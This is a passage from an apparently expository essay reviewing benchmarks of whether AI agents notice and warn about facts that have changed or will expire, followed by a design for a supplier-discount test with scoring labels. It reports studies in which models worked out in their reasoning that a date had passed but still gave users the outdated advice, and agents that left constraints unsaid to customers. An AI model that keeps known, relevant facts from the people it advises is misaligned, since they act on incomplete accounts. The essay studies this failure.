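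Claude Opus 5.5 scored best, answering 46.7% of 880 items correctly. Only 6.5% of its answers were outdated. Another 46.4% were wrong in other ways, and most of those numbers appear nowhere in the recorded history. It did better on percentages (70.8%) than on amounts in kroner (32.9%). The models had no documents or search, so these scores measure memory. An agent that relies on memory for an age limit or a benefit rate may therefore give a number that was never the law. That risk is a stronger reason to look the rule up than the risk of giving a number that is a year out of date.

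Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.5%, but the scoring program couldn't interpret 94% of its answers. The program requires exactly one number on a labelled line and counts refusals as uninterpretable, so the score doesn't show how much Norwegian law the model knows.

### Old failures need a date and a retest

Findings about language models go out of date too. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated the experiments behind 50 widely cited findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They fitted a trend to each effect and called a finding expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remained by September 2026. For example, a 2023 study found that 55% of ChatGPT's citations were fake, so that finding expires once the trend falls to 11% or below.

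By that standard, 44% of the findings had expired, 34% had weakened, 16% persisted, and 6% had become stronger. Five of the nine findings about reasoning had expired. Queen and Zou warn that an effect can remain strong in some models after the finding as a whole has expired, so a company that runs a small, cheap model can't assume that an old problem has gone.

Slow publication makes this worse. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) reports that the models in 1,845 published evaluations had a median age of 474 days since release. In 2026, 68.7% of the evaluations used models at least a year old. The Amazon results, which appeared in 2026 and used models from 2023 and 2024, are typical.

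The age of a result alone doesn't show that the failure has gone away, though. The legal results provide a rough check. At maximum effort, the gap between new-law and old-law cases was 81 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 39 points for Opus 5.5, so about half of it remained. Scores on the Norwegian benchmark hardly changed, at 45.1% for Opus 4.5, 43.9% for Opus 4.6 and 46.7% for Opus 5.5. Someone who reads that models can't handle deadlines should therefore check which models were tested and when, then run the same questions on the model they plan to use.

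The findings that no longer hold were mostly about abilities, such as counting letters or finding a fact in a long text. Those that persisted or grew stronger were mostly about preferences and judgment. Mentioning unprompted that a premise will expire seems closer to judgment than to arithmetic, so models may still fail to do it after they can reliably calculate when the premise expires. This is a guess from the pattern that only a retest could confirm.

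### What a direct question leaves out

In the supplier story, the company asks which supplier to choose. In nearly all of these benchmarks, the question would instead be when the discount ends or what A charges in August 2027, which already shows the model that the date matters. An agent could answer both questions correctly and still recommend A without mentioning month 7. Direct questions also can't reveal false flags, because the model never has to decide whether a date is worth mentioning.

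The benchmarks also mostly cover the past and present. Nicolaysen left deadlines out of the Norwegian benchmark and excluded 23 items from the main analysis because they asked about a date in February 2027, which is later than the legal data was collected. STALE and BlindToChange are closer to testing how an agent behaves in use, but they test it on facts that have already changed.

The Chinese legal benchmark is a partial exception. Its standard prompt asks which provisions apply without mentioning timing, so the model has to notice that the date of the events matters. Huang and colleagues also tested the relevant knowledge separately and found that the nine models had most of it but often failed to use it. When asked directly, the models identified which statute a provision came from with 88% to 100% accuracy, and all scored above 80% on questions about when each law applies.

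Reminding models to consider the timing of events and whether the law applies retroactively, without giving a rule for choosing which version of the law to apply, raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's old-law score from 13.5% to 47.4% and GPT-5.4's from 23.7% to 41.6%. Claude Opus 4.6 gained much less and reached only 11.3%. But Huang and colleagues compared the prompts only on old-law cases, where more suspicion of the new law can only help, so the results don't show how often the same reminder would lead a model to make the legal equivalent of a false flag by applying an old law where the new one governs.

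Models can also fail to say what they know on tasks unrelated to dates. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, gave models 40 research questions from newly accepted papers. When asked for a judgment, GPT-6 Astra correctly classed 98% as unstudied, but it said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. Across 22 models given the same papers, the more capable ones tended to judge more accurately and to have larger gaps between their judgments and what they reported. If the same pattern holds for expiring premises, a model could improve on every date benchmark without warning users more often.

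## When agents know about a change and do not mention it

In an *unprompted test*, the user's request doesn't mention the expiry. If a researcher also asks the same agent about the expiry directly, the difference between the two scores shows how much the agent can work out but doesn't volunteer. Several groups made similar comparisons in 2026, nearly always with facts that had already changed, and found large differences.

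An agent can fail to give a warning for four reasons. In the supplier story, the agent may not notice that A's $80 is temporary. It may notice but fail to work out when the discount ends. It may know the date, 1 July 2027, and not connect it to a contract that runs until December 2028. Or it may make the connection and leave it out of the reply. The company reads "choose A" in every case, so it can't tell from the reply alone what went wrong. The cause matters because an agent that never looked at the terms needs a different remedy from one that worked out the problem and didn't mention it.

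### Agents that never look

*BLINDTOCHANGE* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) tested whether agents with web search discover recent events that rule out an obvious recommendation. Its opening example is the Bayeux Tapestry Museum in Normandy, which is closed until October 2027. Gemini 3.1 Pro found the closure and adjusted its recommendation when asked about the museum's status, but when asked for a Normandy itinerary, it included the museum as an afternoon stop without checking whether it was open.

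The benchmark makes the same comparison for public figures who died or left office between February and June 2026, after the models' training data ended. For example, the computer scientist Tony Hoare died on 5 March 2026. The direct question is whether he is alive. The indirect request is for veteran British computer scientists who could write a new foreword for a book, and an agent passes if it doesn't recommend him. An agent could leave Hoare out by luck, so Phukan and colleagues kept a request for a given model only if that model recommended the person all three times it was tested with search turned off.

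They tested eight models at low and high reasoning effort. These are the median gaps between direct and indirect accuracy when the models used their developers' own search tools:

| Event | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 40.5 points | 27.5 points |
| Departures from office | 18.7 points | 15.0 points |

Individual models differed far more than the medians suggest. When all the models used the same search tool, Claude Opus 4.7 at low effort answered 96.5% of the direct questions about deaths correctly but only 26.5% of the indirect requests. GPT-5.4 at high effort scored 100% on the direct questions and 94.5% on the indirect requests.

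The shared tool also recorded every search, so Phukan and colleagues could sort the failures by what the agent looked for. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and effort level, at least three quarters of the failures on deaths came from runs in which none of the agent's searches could have revealed the death. Failures on departures had more varied causes, but in a median of half of them the agent never explicitly searched for whether the person still held the post.

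Agents rarely failed because they searched badly. Claude Opus 4.7 ran no searches on 68% of the requests about deaths at low effort, but it answered 79% correctly when it ran at least two. Higher effort helped almost entirely because agents searched more. On requests about deaths, higher effort cut failures without a relevant search by 28.9 points on average, and accuracy rose by 28.1 points.

Phukan and colleagues suspect that models check for changes in office more often than for deaths because officeholders change routinely. If so, an agent may look for the end date of a discount, which is obviously temporary, but overlook the end of something that seems settled, such as the freelancer's cover under her mother's health plan.

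### What an explicit end date changes

Sometimes an agent has noticed a fact but doesn't know when it will stop being true. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) studied this problem in *Stale-Document Poisoning*. They collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy where official advice was once correct but had since reversed, and gave models a document with the old advice. A single document often made a model abandon an answer it got right without the document. In medicine, a small Llama model abandoned 30% of these answers and a small Qwen model abandoned 37%. The rates rose to 66% and 75% when the prompt told the models to follow the document.

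For 50 of the cases, Ahmed and colleagues could establish when the old advice stopped applying. They showed each model the same document, question and answer options twice, changing only the date of the question. The old advice still applied on the earlier date but had been replaced by the later one. The score is the share of cases in which the model chose the old answer on the earlier date, minus that share on the later date. A model that always switches correctly scores 1, and a model that ignores the date scores 0.

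| Model | Dates only | End date in a sentence | End date in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

With dates alone, the models barely reacted. Once the prompt specified when the advice stopped applying, the two large models switched almost every time, but the small ones improved much less.

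Ahmed and colleagues conclude that capable models can apply an explicit rule about validity but don't reliably infer it from ordinary dates. This fairly describes the results, but the prompts that gave only dates didn't include the date when the old advice stopped applying. To switch correctly, a model had to remember that the advice had changed and roughly when. Part of the low score may therefore reflect missing knowledge rather than poor reasoning.

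The practical lesson for an agent choosing a supplier is to find the end date and record it as an end date. A note such as "price page dated 1 December 2026" resembles the weak condition, while "discount applies until 1 July 2027" resembles the strong one. However, the prompt in this experiment drew the models' attention to the issue by also requiring them to state whether the document applied, which the supplier's customer wouldn't do.

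### Correct arithmetic, unchanged advice

*Before You Continue* (2026) presents a benchmark of time-dependent rules in everyday conversations, such as intervals between doses of medicine, drying times and storage limits for food. In one conversation, a patient is due to have a tooth out under sedation at 11:30, and the assistant has explained that clear fluids are fine only until two hours before arrival. At 10:05 the patient asks whether to drink a bottle of water in big gulps or steady sips. Kimi K3 recommended steady sips, although the cutoff had passed 35 minutes earlier.

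The premise "the patient may still drink" was due to expire at 9:30, and the conversation included that time. By 10:05 the premise was stale. In every violation in the benchmark, as in this one, the user is breaking a rule at the time of the message, or has just broken one, by acting too late or too early. No request concerns an action that is fine today but will cause trouble next month.

Part of the benchmark tests 13 models on 33 scenarios, each in three versions. In one version, the user asks how much time has passed or remains. In another, the user makes an ordinary request, like the one about gulps and sips. The last repeats the ordinary request but adds the current time and the elapsed time to the system prompt, which holds the model's standing instructions. A reply counts as a catch only if it identifies the timing conflict and changes the advice.

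The models got the duration right in 85.0% of cases. They caught 33.2% of the violations in ordinary requests and 62.6% when the system prompt stated the timing. The 286 violations that they missed in ordinary requests fall into three groups:

| What happened in the other versions | Missed violations |
|---|---|
| The model got the duration wrong | 60 (21%) |
| It got the duration right and caught the violation once the prompt stated the timing | 119 (42%) |
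| It got the duration right and missed the violation even with the timing stated | 107 (37%) |

So difficulty with the sum can explain only about a fifth of the misses. In the largest group, the model could do the sum but apparently didn't do it, or didn't use it, when the request was about something else. In the last group, it had the rule and the elapsed time but still didn't connect them to the request. Each model answered each version only once, so some cases will have landed in the wrong group by chance.

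A larger set of 3,418 inputs gave similar averages, with 92.4% of durations correct and 30.5% of violations caught. The average hides a wide spread:

| Model | Durations correct | Violations caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.7% | 84.9% | 7.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 47.8% | 2.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100.0% | 47.1% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.3% | 36.6% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 95.7% | 8.3% | 0.4% |
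| GPT-4o mini | 52.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Claude Opus 5 also caught all 33 violations in the smaller set and raised no false alarms there, so the failure is common among current models but not universal. Opus 5's lead on the larger set comes partly from warning more readily, since it also had the highest rate of false alarms there.

The conversations behind these percentages were selected from a larger set because models performed differently on them, which removed many easy ones. Other language models did most of the scoring, and a human annotator agreed with them only moderately on a sample from the larger set. The annotator also judged some supposedly correct replies to be false alarms, so the true rate of false alarms may be higher than the average of 2%.

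Comparisons between matched conversations show what makes a warning less likely. Models caught 36.1% of violations when every message carried a timestamp, but only 18.6% when they had just the current time and the time of the original event, which was enough to work out how much time had passed. They caught 42.3% when the user described the action as happening now and 29.0% when the message merely assumed it. Eight exchanges of small talk between the rule and the request reduced the rate from 19.2% to 12.9%. Even when the consequences were serious, in cases involving medication, medical procedures or emergencies, models caught only 35.5% of violations.

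Some conversations gave no time information, so the right response was to ask for it. The models asked in 3.7% of these cases. An agent that reads "discount for the first six billing periods" without a start date also needs to ask for the missing date.

STALE tests for a similar gap when a user's life changes. Chao and colleagues wrote 400 scenarios in which a later message makes an earlier one out of date without openly contradicting it. They placed both messages in long conversation histories and gave each model three queries. In the scenario where a cyclist breaks a leg, the first query asks directly whether the user still cycles to work. The second asks for a commute plan for the week without mentioning cycling or the injury. The third assumes the user still rides every day and asks for a bike maintenance plan.

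Some scenarios change a fact that the user stated earlier, as when someone who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities in a new apartment in Portland. Others change a different fact that the old one depends on, as in the broken leg example. In both kinds, the change has already happened by the time of the query.

| Query | Gemini 3.1 Pro, same fact | Gemini 3.1 Pro, dependent fact | GPT-5.4, same fact | GPT-5.4, dependent fact |
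|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 92% | 69% | 35% | 9% |
| Ordinary request | 71% | 55% | 29% | 17% |
| Loaded request | 30% | 14% | 2% | 2% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average of the models that Chao and colleagues compared, at 55.2%. It usually recognized the change when asked about it directly, so many of its other failures come from not applying a change it could recognize. GPT-5.4 mostly failed the direct question too, which suggests that it often didn't register the change at all. The same low score on an ordinary request can therefore have different causes in different models, and only asking about the change directly can distinguish them.

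The loaded requests matter for expiring premises because people often build a premise into an instruction, as when a manager tells an agent "since A is cheaper, draft the order." Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted the outdated assumption in most of these requests, even where it could have said the assumption was wrong.

Better record-keeping closes only part of this gap. Chao and colleagues built a prototype memory system that marks old memories as out of date when new evidence arrives, and tested it with GPT-4o mini. On loaded requests, the system raised the model's pass rate from 0% to 78% when the request was about the same fact, and from 0% to 75% when it was about a dependent fact. On ordinary requests, the rates rose from 11% to 32% and from 1.5% to 43%. Marking a premise as stale thus did more to stop the model from accepting a false statement than to make it adjust its advice unprompted.

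### Reasoning that doesn't reach the user

Four of the five models that Su and colleagues tested expose their reasoning, so the researchers could compare that reasoning with the replies to the user. They used the health check and 13 other kinds of appointment, such as visa interviews and thesis defenses, and added five more for some comparisons. They kept each conversation the same, moved a virtual clock past the appointment date and had the user ask how to plan the evening. The agents could call a tool to read the clock. The conversations were synthetic and in Chinese.

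These four models answered at least 69 of 70 direct questions about dates correctly. When the request gave no date, they called the clock 93.5% of the time. In 342 of 346 replies written after the appointment date, the model's reasoning included the fact that the date had passed. Yet in 116 of those 342, the model still told the user to prepare for the appointment. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, noted that 6 May was over and then told the user to copy down the 6 May details and try again tomorrow. That advice repeated a plan in the user's old notes almost word for word.

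Two models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-397B, produced 111 of the 116 contradictory replies. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash produced none in 84 attempts, so a buyer can't assume every model has this fault. The results also depend on whether a test counts awareness that appears only in a model's reasoning. According to Su and colleagues, another benchmark, TIMEBench, gives credit for awareness in either the reasoning or the reply. All 116 contradictory replies could pass under that rule, though users would still get the wrong advice.

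The failure clearly comes after the model has worked out the date. Its reasoning shows only that it identified the date as past, so it is harder to tell whether it also inferred that preparation was pointless and wrote the wrong thing anyway.

Su and colleagues then supplied the date in different ways. They counted the replies that still treated the appointment as upcoming and compared that count with the one for the same tasks when the agent had to read the clock itself.

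| What the agent received | Matched pairs | Wrong when it had to read the clock | Wrong with the added information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's date in the user's request | 118 | 71 | 28 |
| A clock reading before it replied | 124 | 73 | 32 |
| A note with both dates that said whether the appointment had passed | 123 | 73 | 0 |

The note eliminated the error, although it often contained nothing that the models hadn't already worked out. It may have worked better than the system prompt in *Before You Continue* because it left the model less to do. That prompt gave the elapsed time, which the model still had to compare with the rule, while the note from Su and colleagues gave the result of the comparison. For the supplier, the equivalent would be "the discount ends 18 months before the contract does" rather than "the discount ends on 1 July 2027". Nobody appears to have tested whether this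 works for a future date.

As a side effect of the note, the model used wording associated with a completed event in 54% of the replies that followed, although nothing in the record showed whether the user had attended. The count includes hedged mentions, so it overstates the number of false claims. Still, a model can easily replace a failed premise with one that nobody has checked.

Longer pauses didn't help the models notice that the plan was out of date. When the conversation already included a clock reading, 18 of 93 replies treated the appointment as upcoming after a 30-day pause, and 30 of 93 did so after a 120-day pause.

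In customer service, an agent often holds information that the customer can't see. Li, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Is Not Telling*, examined what such agents pass on, using simulated retail and airline customers. They looked for five kinds of disclosure:

- corrections of something the user has wrong
- the available options
- constraints, such as a rule that changes are possible only before an order ships
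- consequences, such as the size and timing of a refund
- useful information that the agent looked up without a request

None of the experiments concerned expiry as such, but a good flag contains a constraint and a consequence.

In one retail conversation, a customer wanted to cancel a garden hose, but the shop's system could cancel only the entire order. In one run, the agent explained this, and the customer decided to keep the order. In another run, the agent had to write private thoughts before each step. It asked the customer to confirm the cancellation but didn't mention the rule, and the customer agreed.

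Li and colleagues matched failed runs with successful runs of the same task. The failed runs lacked corrections and constraints most often and options least often. The researchers then inserted the missing information into the failed conversations just before the customer's last decision and let the agent continue from there. They compared this with making the reply longer and with adding the agent's own private thoughts.

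| Text added to the failed run | First wrong action corrected | Task completed in the end |
|---|---|---|
| More words, no new information | 6.1% | 19.0% |
| The agent's own thoughts from the failed run | 6.5% | 15.4% |
| Missing information from a successful run | 11.7% | 20.3% |
| Thoughts from a successful run that also used private thinking | 16.4% | 25.6% |

Giving the agent the missing information nearly doubled the share of first actions that it corrected, although from a low base. It hardly changed the share of tasks that ended well. Undisclosed changes explain some of the failures in these simulations, but agents also failed for other reasons.

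Adding the failed agents' private thoughts to the conversation had about the same effect as adding padding. It should have helped if the agents had usually worked out the crucial constraint and left it unsaid. In the hose example, the thoughts that Li and colleagues print concern the refund method and the reason for cancelling, and they don't mention the rule about whole orders. The agent had access to the rule but showed little sign of having considered it. Many of these omissions therefore look like failures to connect a rule to the customer's decision, which happen before the agent chooses what to say.

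Telling agents to disclose relevant states, constraints, options and consequences before asking for a decision helped. When GPT-4o was required to think privately, the instruction raised its average success rate from 52.3% to 57.6%, about the same as the 57.8% it achieved without either the thinking or the instruction. The main experiments used GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1, which are well behind current models, so the size of the effect may have changed.

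### No direct test of a known future end date

Each study separates some causes of a missing warning better than others, and the studies differ in whether the fact had already changed when the user asked.

| Study | Failure it separates best | State of the fact at the request |
|---|---|---|
| Phukan and colleagues | Not noticed | Already changed |
| Ahmed and colleagues | End date not known | Still in force on one date, replaced on the other |
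| *Before You Continue* | Date not computed, or not connected to the decision | Rule already broken |
| Chao and colleagues | Not connected, once the model passes the direct question | Already changed |
| Su and colleagues | Not connected or not said, after the model has worked out the date | Appointment date already past |
| Li and colleagues | Not said, though often not connected either | No expiry involved |

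No published experiment appears to test the supplier's situation itself. Such an experiment would check whether an agent mentions, without being prompted, that a premise will expire while someone is still relying on it.

Ahmed and colleagues tested models on an expiring premise. On the earlier of their two dates, the old advice was still in force and the prompt stated when it would stop applying. The large models rightly followed the advice, but they had to choose between two fixed answers, so they could not add that it would soon change. Merimi and colleagues evaluate a decision when someone carries it out, whereas most benchmarks on time evaluate the model when it answers. However, the news in their experiments arrives only after the decision. ContractBench uses links with a computable expiry time, but it tests what the agent does with them rather than what it tells a user about a longer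 commitment.

*TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is probably the nearest test of unprompted warnings. A user mentions a fact early in a conversation, such as leaving a cello in the trunk of a taxi, and then talks about other things. Later the user sends a message that makes the fact important, such as "I've arrived," and the agent should bring it up. One group of 143 scenarios involves upcoming deadlines. The agent has to work out the timing from details such as a time of day or a task that takes 45 minutes, and remind the user without being asked.

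As in the supplier story, these scenarios involve a future date and a user who doesn't bring it up, but here the agent only has to remind the user of a deadline. It doesn't have to choose between options whose ranking depends on the date, or ask how long a commitment will outlast a fact.

Zhang and colleagues also found that models that give more reminders can do so indiscriminately. At high reasoning effort, GPT-5.2 gave the needed reminder in 98% of the basic cases, but it correctly stayed silent in only 44% of the cases where the conversation had already resolved the problem. GPT-4o gave 63% of the needed reminders and correctly stayed silent 83% of the time. TriggerBench had no resolved cases in its deadline scenarios, so it doesn't measure how often models give unnecessary reminders about dates.

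Another benchmark, *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026), tests whether agents act at the right time. Agents go through a simulated week and must carry out tasks when they fall due, such as taking medicine at 21:00 or booking an appointment once a slot opens. The best set-up scored 65.1% on a measure that penalizes both missed and mistaken actions. Acting on time would help an agent send the company a reminder in June 2027, but it would not help the agent flag the discount before the company signs.

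Evidence about changed facts still gives us some idea of what to expect with facts that will expire. In *Before You Continue* and STALE, the conversation contained the facts that the model needed, just as A's price page contains the line about month 6. Models that could answer direct questions about those facts often gave advice that ignored them. A future end date does not remove the difficulty of using known facts when giving advice.

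A future change may even be harder to act on. When a fact has already changed, a careless reply conflicts with something that is true now, such as the museum being shut or the appointment having passed. But on 10 December, "A charges $80 a month" is true and nothing on the page contradicts it, so the agent has to think ahead to July to see any problem.

The agent's task could also be easier in some ways. Most of the failures that Phukan and colleagues found in cases about deaths came from agents that didn't search for news, and an agent that has A's price page open doesn't need to. The company's request also includes the words "for two years", which could prompt the agent to compare that period with a six-month discount. But if the discount's terms are in a separate order form, the agent again has to decide to look for them.

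The exact percentages don't carry over to expiring discounts. The 30.5% catch rate is for broken time rules, and it averages models that range from 0.1% to 84.9%. The low false alarm rate is an equally unreliable guide. In *Before You Continue*, the timing rule either allows an action or forbids it, so a model can tell whether a warning is needed by comparing two times. An agent that compared only the dates would raise a false flag for the company with the eight-month need, because A stays cheaper despite the price rise.

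## Building and scoring a test

A test of the supplier's situation needs cases where a price change matters and cases where it doesn't. If every case required a warning, an agent could get a perfect score by warning about every date.

### Four versions of one decision

Each item starts with a request that leaves out the price change, such as "Which of these suppliers should we choose? We'll need the service for two years from 1 January 2027." The agent also gets a price page from each supplier, with one price for the early months and one for the later months. B charges $95 throughout and costs $2,280 over the two years. Only the numbers on A's page differ between versions:

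| Version | A's early price | A's later price | A over 24 months | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material expiry | $80 for months 1–6 | $120 from month 7 | $2,640 | B |
| Expiry that changes nothing | $80 for months 1–6 | $90 from month 7 | $2,100 | A |
| Expiry after the two years | $80 for months 1–30 | $120 from month 31 | $1,920 | A |
| No expiry | $80 for months 1–6 | $80 from month 7 | $1,920 | A |

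The agent should flag the price change only in the material version. When the price rises to $90, A is still cheaper and no one has to act, as long as the company can afford the increase. A company profile can show that it can, if the same profile appears in all four versions. The page with no expiry still lists two prices, but B's page does too, so the repetition doesn't stand out.

The tester gives the agent each version twice, in separate conversations. One contains only the request, which makes it an unprompted test. In the other, the tester asks directly, "Does either supplier's price change during our two years, and does that affect which one we should choose?" In a shared conversation, the direct question would give away the answer to the request.

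An agent can get the material version right without flagging anything, by adding up the totals and recommending B. The tester can make the flag necessary by adding to every version an exit clause that lets customers leave A after month 6 with 30 days' notice. In the material version, the company should then start with A and give notice by 1 June 2027, a date it may well miss unless the agent mentions it. In the other versions, the company should stay with A.

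Small price differences make items harder. Without the exit clause, a later price of $99 leaves A $18 cheaper over 24 months, while $101 makes B $18 cheaper. An agent that reacts to any increase will treat these two pages the same way. In the larger set in *Before You Continue*, 44% of the inputs are near misses of this kind, close to a time limit but on the permitted side. Another hard item keeps the rise to $120 but changes the requested period from two years to eight months. A is then the better choice, although its price page is the same as in the material version.

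A test needs more than one story, because an agent may be good at price pages and bad at visas. Each story also needs more than one run. When Su and colleagues repeated 48 of their cases, only 35 got the same judgment in every run on whether the reply treated a past appointment as upcoming.

### Keeping the answer out of the wording

A single word on the price page can reveal the answer to the agent. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) presents MemStrata, a memory system that retires a stored fact when a newer one contradicts it, and proposes a "marker-free" rule for testing such systems. The tests concern facts that have already changed. For example, an agent might read that a session timeout is 1,800 seconds, later read that it is 3,600 seconds, and then have to give the current value. The two sentences differ only in the number, and an automatic check rejects words such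 as "old", "current", "deprecated" and "outdated", so only the order of the sentences shows which is newer.

An earlier benchmark had labelled the old facts as outdated. Yadav reports that removing the label cut the accuracy of competing systems by up to 14 points, although the paper's appendix gives 14 points for one system and 18 for another. MemStrata lost 4 points. The competing systems had evidently gained much of their accuracy from the label. All of Yadav's experiments used one small model to answer the questions, so a current agent could lose more or less accuracy.

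The rule must change for an expiring premise, because the end date has to be somewhere in the documents. The tester can keep every word the same across the four versions and change only the numbers. This excludes "introductory", "temporary" and "expires", which would make no sense on the page where the price stays at $80. Many real pages, including US broadband labels, do contain such words, so a separate set of items with them is worth having. That set needs its own score, since an agent may do well on it just by reacting to the words.

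The request can also reveal the answer, as in "Which supplier is cheaper in the long run?" Zhang and colleagues guarded against this in TriggerBench by dropping any scenario where the user's final message alone was enough to prompt the reminder. A tester can check for this by sending the supplier request without the price pages. If the agent still warns about discounts that end, its warning in the full test is poor evidence that it read supplier A's page.

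Zhang and colleagues also required that a strong model be able to solve each scenario with the unrelated conversation removed. For the supplier items, this check should use the direct question, because a failure on the unprompted request may be the fault under study. If a strong model can't answer the direct question from two short price pages, the item is probably ambiguous or has the wrong answer key.

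### Generating the versions by program

A program can write the pages and the answer key from the same numbers. Suppose A charges $80 a month for *d* months and *p* dollars a month afterwards, and the company needs the service for *n* months. If *d* is less than *n*, A costs 80*d* + *p*(*n* − *d*), and the expiry is material when that total exceeds 95*n*. With the exit clause, any later price above $95 makes the expiry material, because the company can save money by switching. *Before You Continue* likewise uses a program to derive the right response from each rule and its times, so nobody writes a label by hand.

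This gets harder when the agent can also open a contract, an order form and a billing system. If the tester changes the discount in only one of them, the agent will find a contradiction that has nothing to do with the test. *The World Won't Stay Still* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes ProEvolve, a method for changing a whole test environment programmatically. It represents the environment as a graph that links kinds of data to the tools that use them. To let an online shop accept payment by instalments, for example, a language model proposes an edit to the graph, and the system updates the data, the tools and their tests to match. Other edits add shortcuts or remove tools.

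ProEvolve started with one shop environment that had 51 tools and produced 200 versions of it and 3,000 tasks. Testing found no faults in the tool code of 96% of the shop versions, but the figure was 87% for a smaller airline environment. A tester who uses generated environments therefore has to filter out the broken ones.

Because the versions are linked, a tester can trace a drop in performance to a particular kind of change. When tools were removed, GPT-5's success rate fell from 56% to 45%, and its average number of tool calls per task rose from 8.1 to 20.6 because it kept retrying tools that no longer worked. These changes happen before the agent starts work, and the researchers leave changes to policies and permissions for later. To cover expiring premises, the graph would also need expiry dates, so that moving the end of A's discount from month 6 to month 30 would update the contract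 and every later invoice. If the agent only reads two price pages, a spreadsheet can replace the graph.

### Scoring the replies

Four labels cover the ways in which an agent can get a flag right or wrong.

| Label | Version | Example reply |
|---|---|---|
| Missed | Material | "Choose A. It costs $80 a month and B costs $95." |
| Mentioned without the consequence | Material | "Choose A. The $80 price applies for the first six months." |
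| Full flag | Material | "A's price rises to $120 on 1 July 2027, so A would cost $2,640 over two years. B costs $2,280, so choose B." |
| False flag | Any other | "A's price rises on 1 July 2027, so think twice before committing to it." |

The recommendation needs a separate score. "Choose B", with no explanation, is the right choice and a missed flag.

In their study of customer service agents, Li and colleagues counted a constraint or consequence as disclosed only if the annotator could quote the words that supported the label. Annotators saw what the customer would see, but not the agent's private reasoning. In this test, a flag should count as full only if the annotator can quote words that state the premise, the date it lapses and the consequence.

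The versions that call for no flag need a clear rule for scoring arithmetic. When A's price rises to $90, an agent might write "6 × $80 + 18 × $90 = $2,100, so A is cheaper." This shouldn't count as a false flag, because it mentions the price change only to calculate the correct total. A reply should count as a false flag if it tells the company to reconsider or take precautions.

*Before You Continue* also scores each scenario as a pair of cases, one where the action is a violation and one where it is allowed. A model succeeds only if it catches the violation and raises no false alarm in the other case. The 13 models succeeded on 32.5% of the pairs in the smaller set. The same rule for the supplier scenario would require a full flag in the material version and no false flag in the other three, so an agent that warns every time would get no credit.

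Some decisions lead to several actions that don't all depend on the same premise. Suppose the agent is about to sign with supplier A and book training that staff will need whichever supplier is chosen. If A turns out to be more expensive, the agent should not sign but should still book the training. *NAQD Env* (Abouzahra, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this kind of selective withdrawal. Each premise is classed as a fact that must be true, a permission that must be in force, or an obstacle that must be absent. Each action lists the premises it needs, and some actions also list an alternative set that would be sufficient.

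Events then arrive, such as a failed check, a revoked permission or an order to stop. After each event, the model chooses one of eight options for every action, including proceed, verify, withdraw and resume. If a supplier's certificate turns out to be invalid, the model must withdraw an action that needs it but should go ahead with one that can rely on another valid certificate. Because the dependencies are explicit, a program can work out the right option and score the replies without using a model as a judge.

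Abouzahra tested three small models on 350 scenarios, each with three prompts. The models withdrew at most 6% of the actions that had just lost their support. With the main prompt, Llama 3.1 8B withdrew nothing, so a test that counted only withdrawals of actions that still had support would have given it a perfect score. Qwen2.5 7B attempted forbidden actions in fewer scenarios than the others, but it did less useful work because it more often asked for verification or declined.

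The premises in NAQD Env change after the model has its plan, and the scenario states each change, so the results don't concern expiring premises. The tested models also have only 3 to 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading ones. A supplier test can still use the design by listing which actions depend on the discount and scoring each one separately.

The supplier test can also use Abouzahra's check on the scoring, which is to run scripted agents that always respond the same way. In a trial of 30 scenarios, an agent that always proceeded broke the rules in every one, and an agent that always declined broke none but got no scenario fully right. Here, one script would flag every date and the other would never flag anything. If either gets a good overall score, the scoring needs fixing.

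### A worked example

In an invented example, a tester writes 100 stories, each in four versions. In the material versions, the agent gives a full flag in 62 of 100 unprompted conversations and finds the expiry in 94 of 100 when asked, a gap of 32 points. Better arithmetic or reading could help with at most the six expiries that the agent didn't find when asked, so most of the 38 missing flags need some other remedy.

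The 95% confidence interval for 62 of 100 runs from about 52% to 71%. A simple way to get it is to add two successes and two failures, which gives 64 of 104, and then apply the usual formula:

64/104 ± 1.96 × √(0.615 × 0.385 / 104) = 61.5% ± 9.4 points.

If the agent found all 62 of those expiries when asked, the interval for the gap is about 23 to 41 points. So the gap is real, but the tester couldn't tell this agent from one that flags 66%. The calculation also treats the stories as independent. A hundred price pages with different numbers contain much less information than a hundred different situations, so *Before You Continue* computes its intervals by resampling whole templates instead of single inputs.

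Suppose the agent raises a false flag in 18% of the decisions without a material expiry, and 10% of real decisions have one. Out of 1,000 decisions, 100 have a material expiry, and the agent flags 62 of them. It also raises 162 false flags in the other 900, so only 62 of its 224 flags, or 28%, are right. To make half of its flags right without catching more expiries, the agent would need a false-flag rate below 7%.

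### Checking a model used as judge

Testing 100 stories in four versions, with two ways of asking and three runs of each, produces 2,400 replies to label. A language model can label most of them, but people have to check its labeling first. Two people should independently label the same sample without knowing which agent wrote each reply. Their agreement shows how clear the rubric is and how well the model could be expected to do.

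Researchers usually report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable AI behaviour, kappa was 0.71 between the judge and the human raters and 0.76 between the humans, so the judge agreed with the humans nearly as much as they agreed with each other. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), which uses Brazilian university entrance exams, two people reached 0.82 with each other, but the judge reached only 0.69 with one and 0.64 with the other. Its main error was accepting answers that the humans rejected. A similarly lenient judge of flags would count a vague caveat as a full flag.

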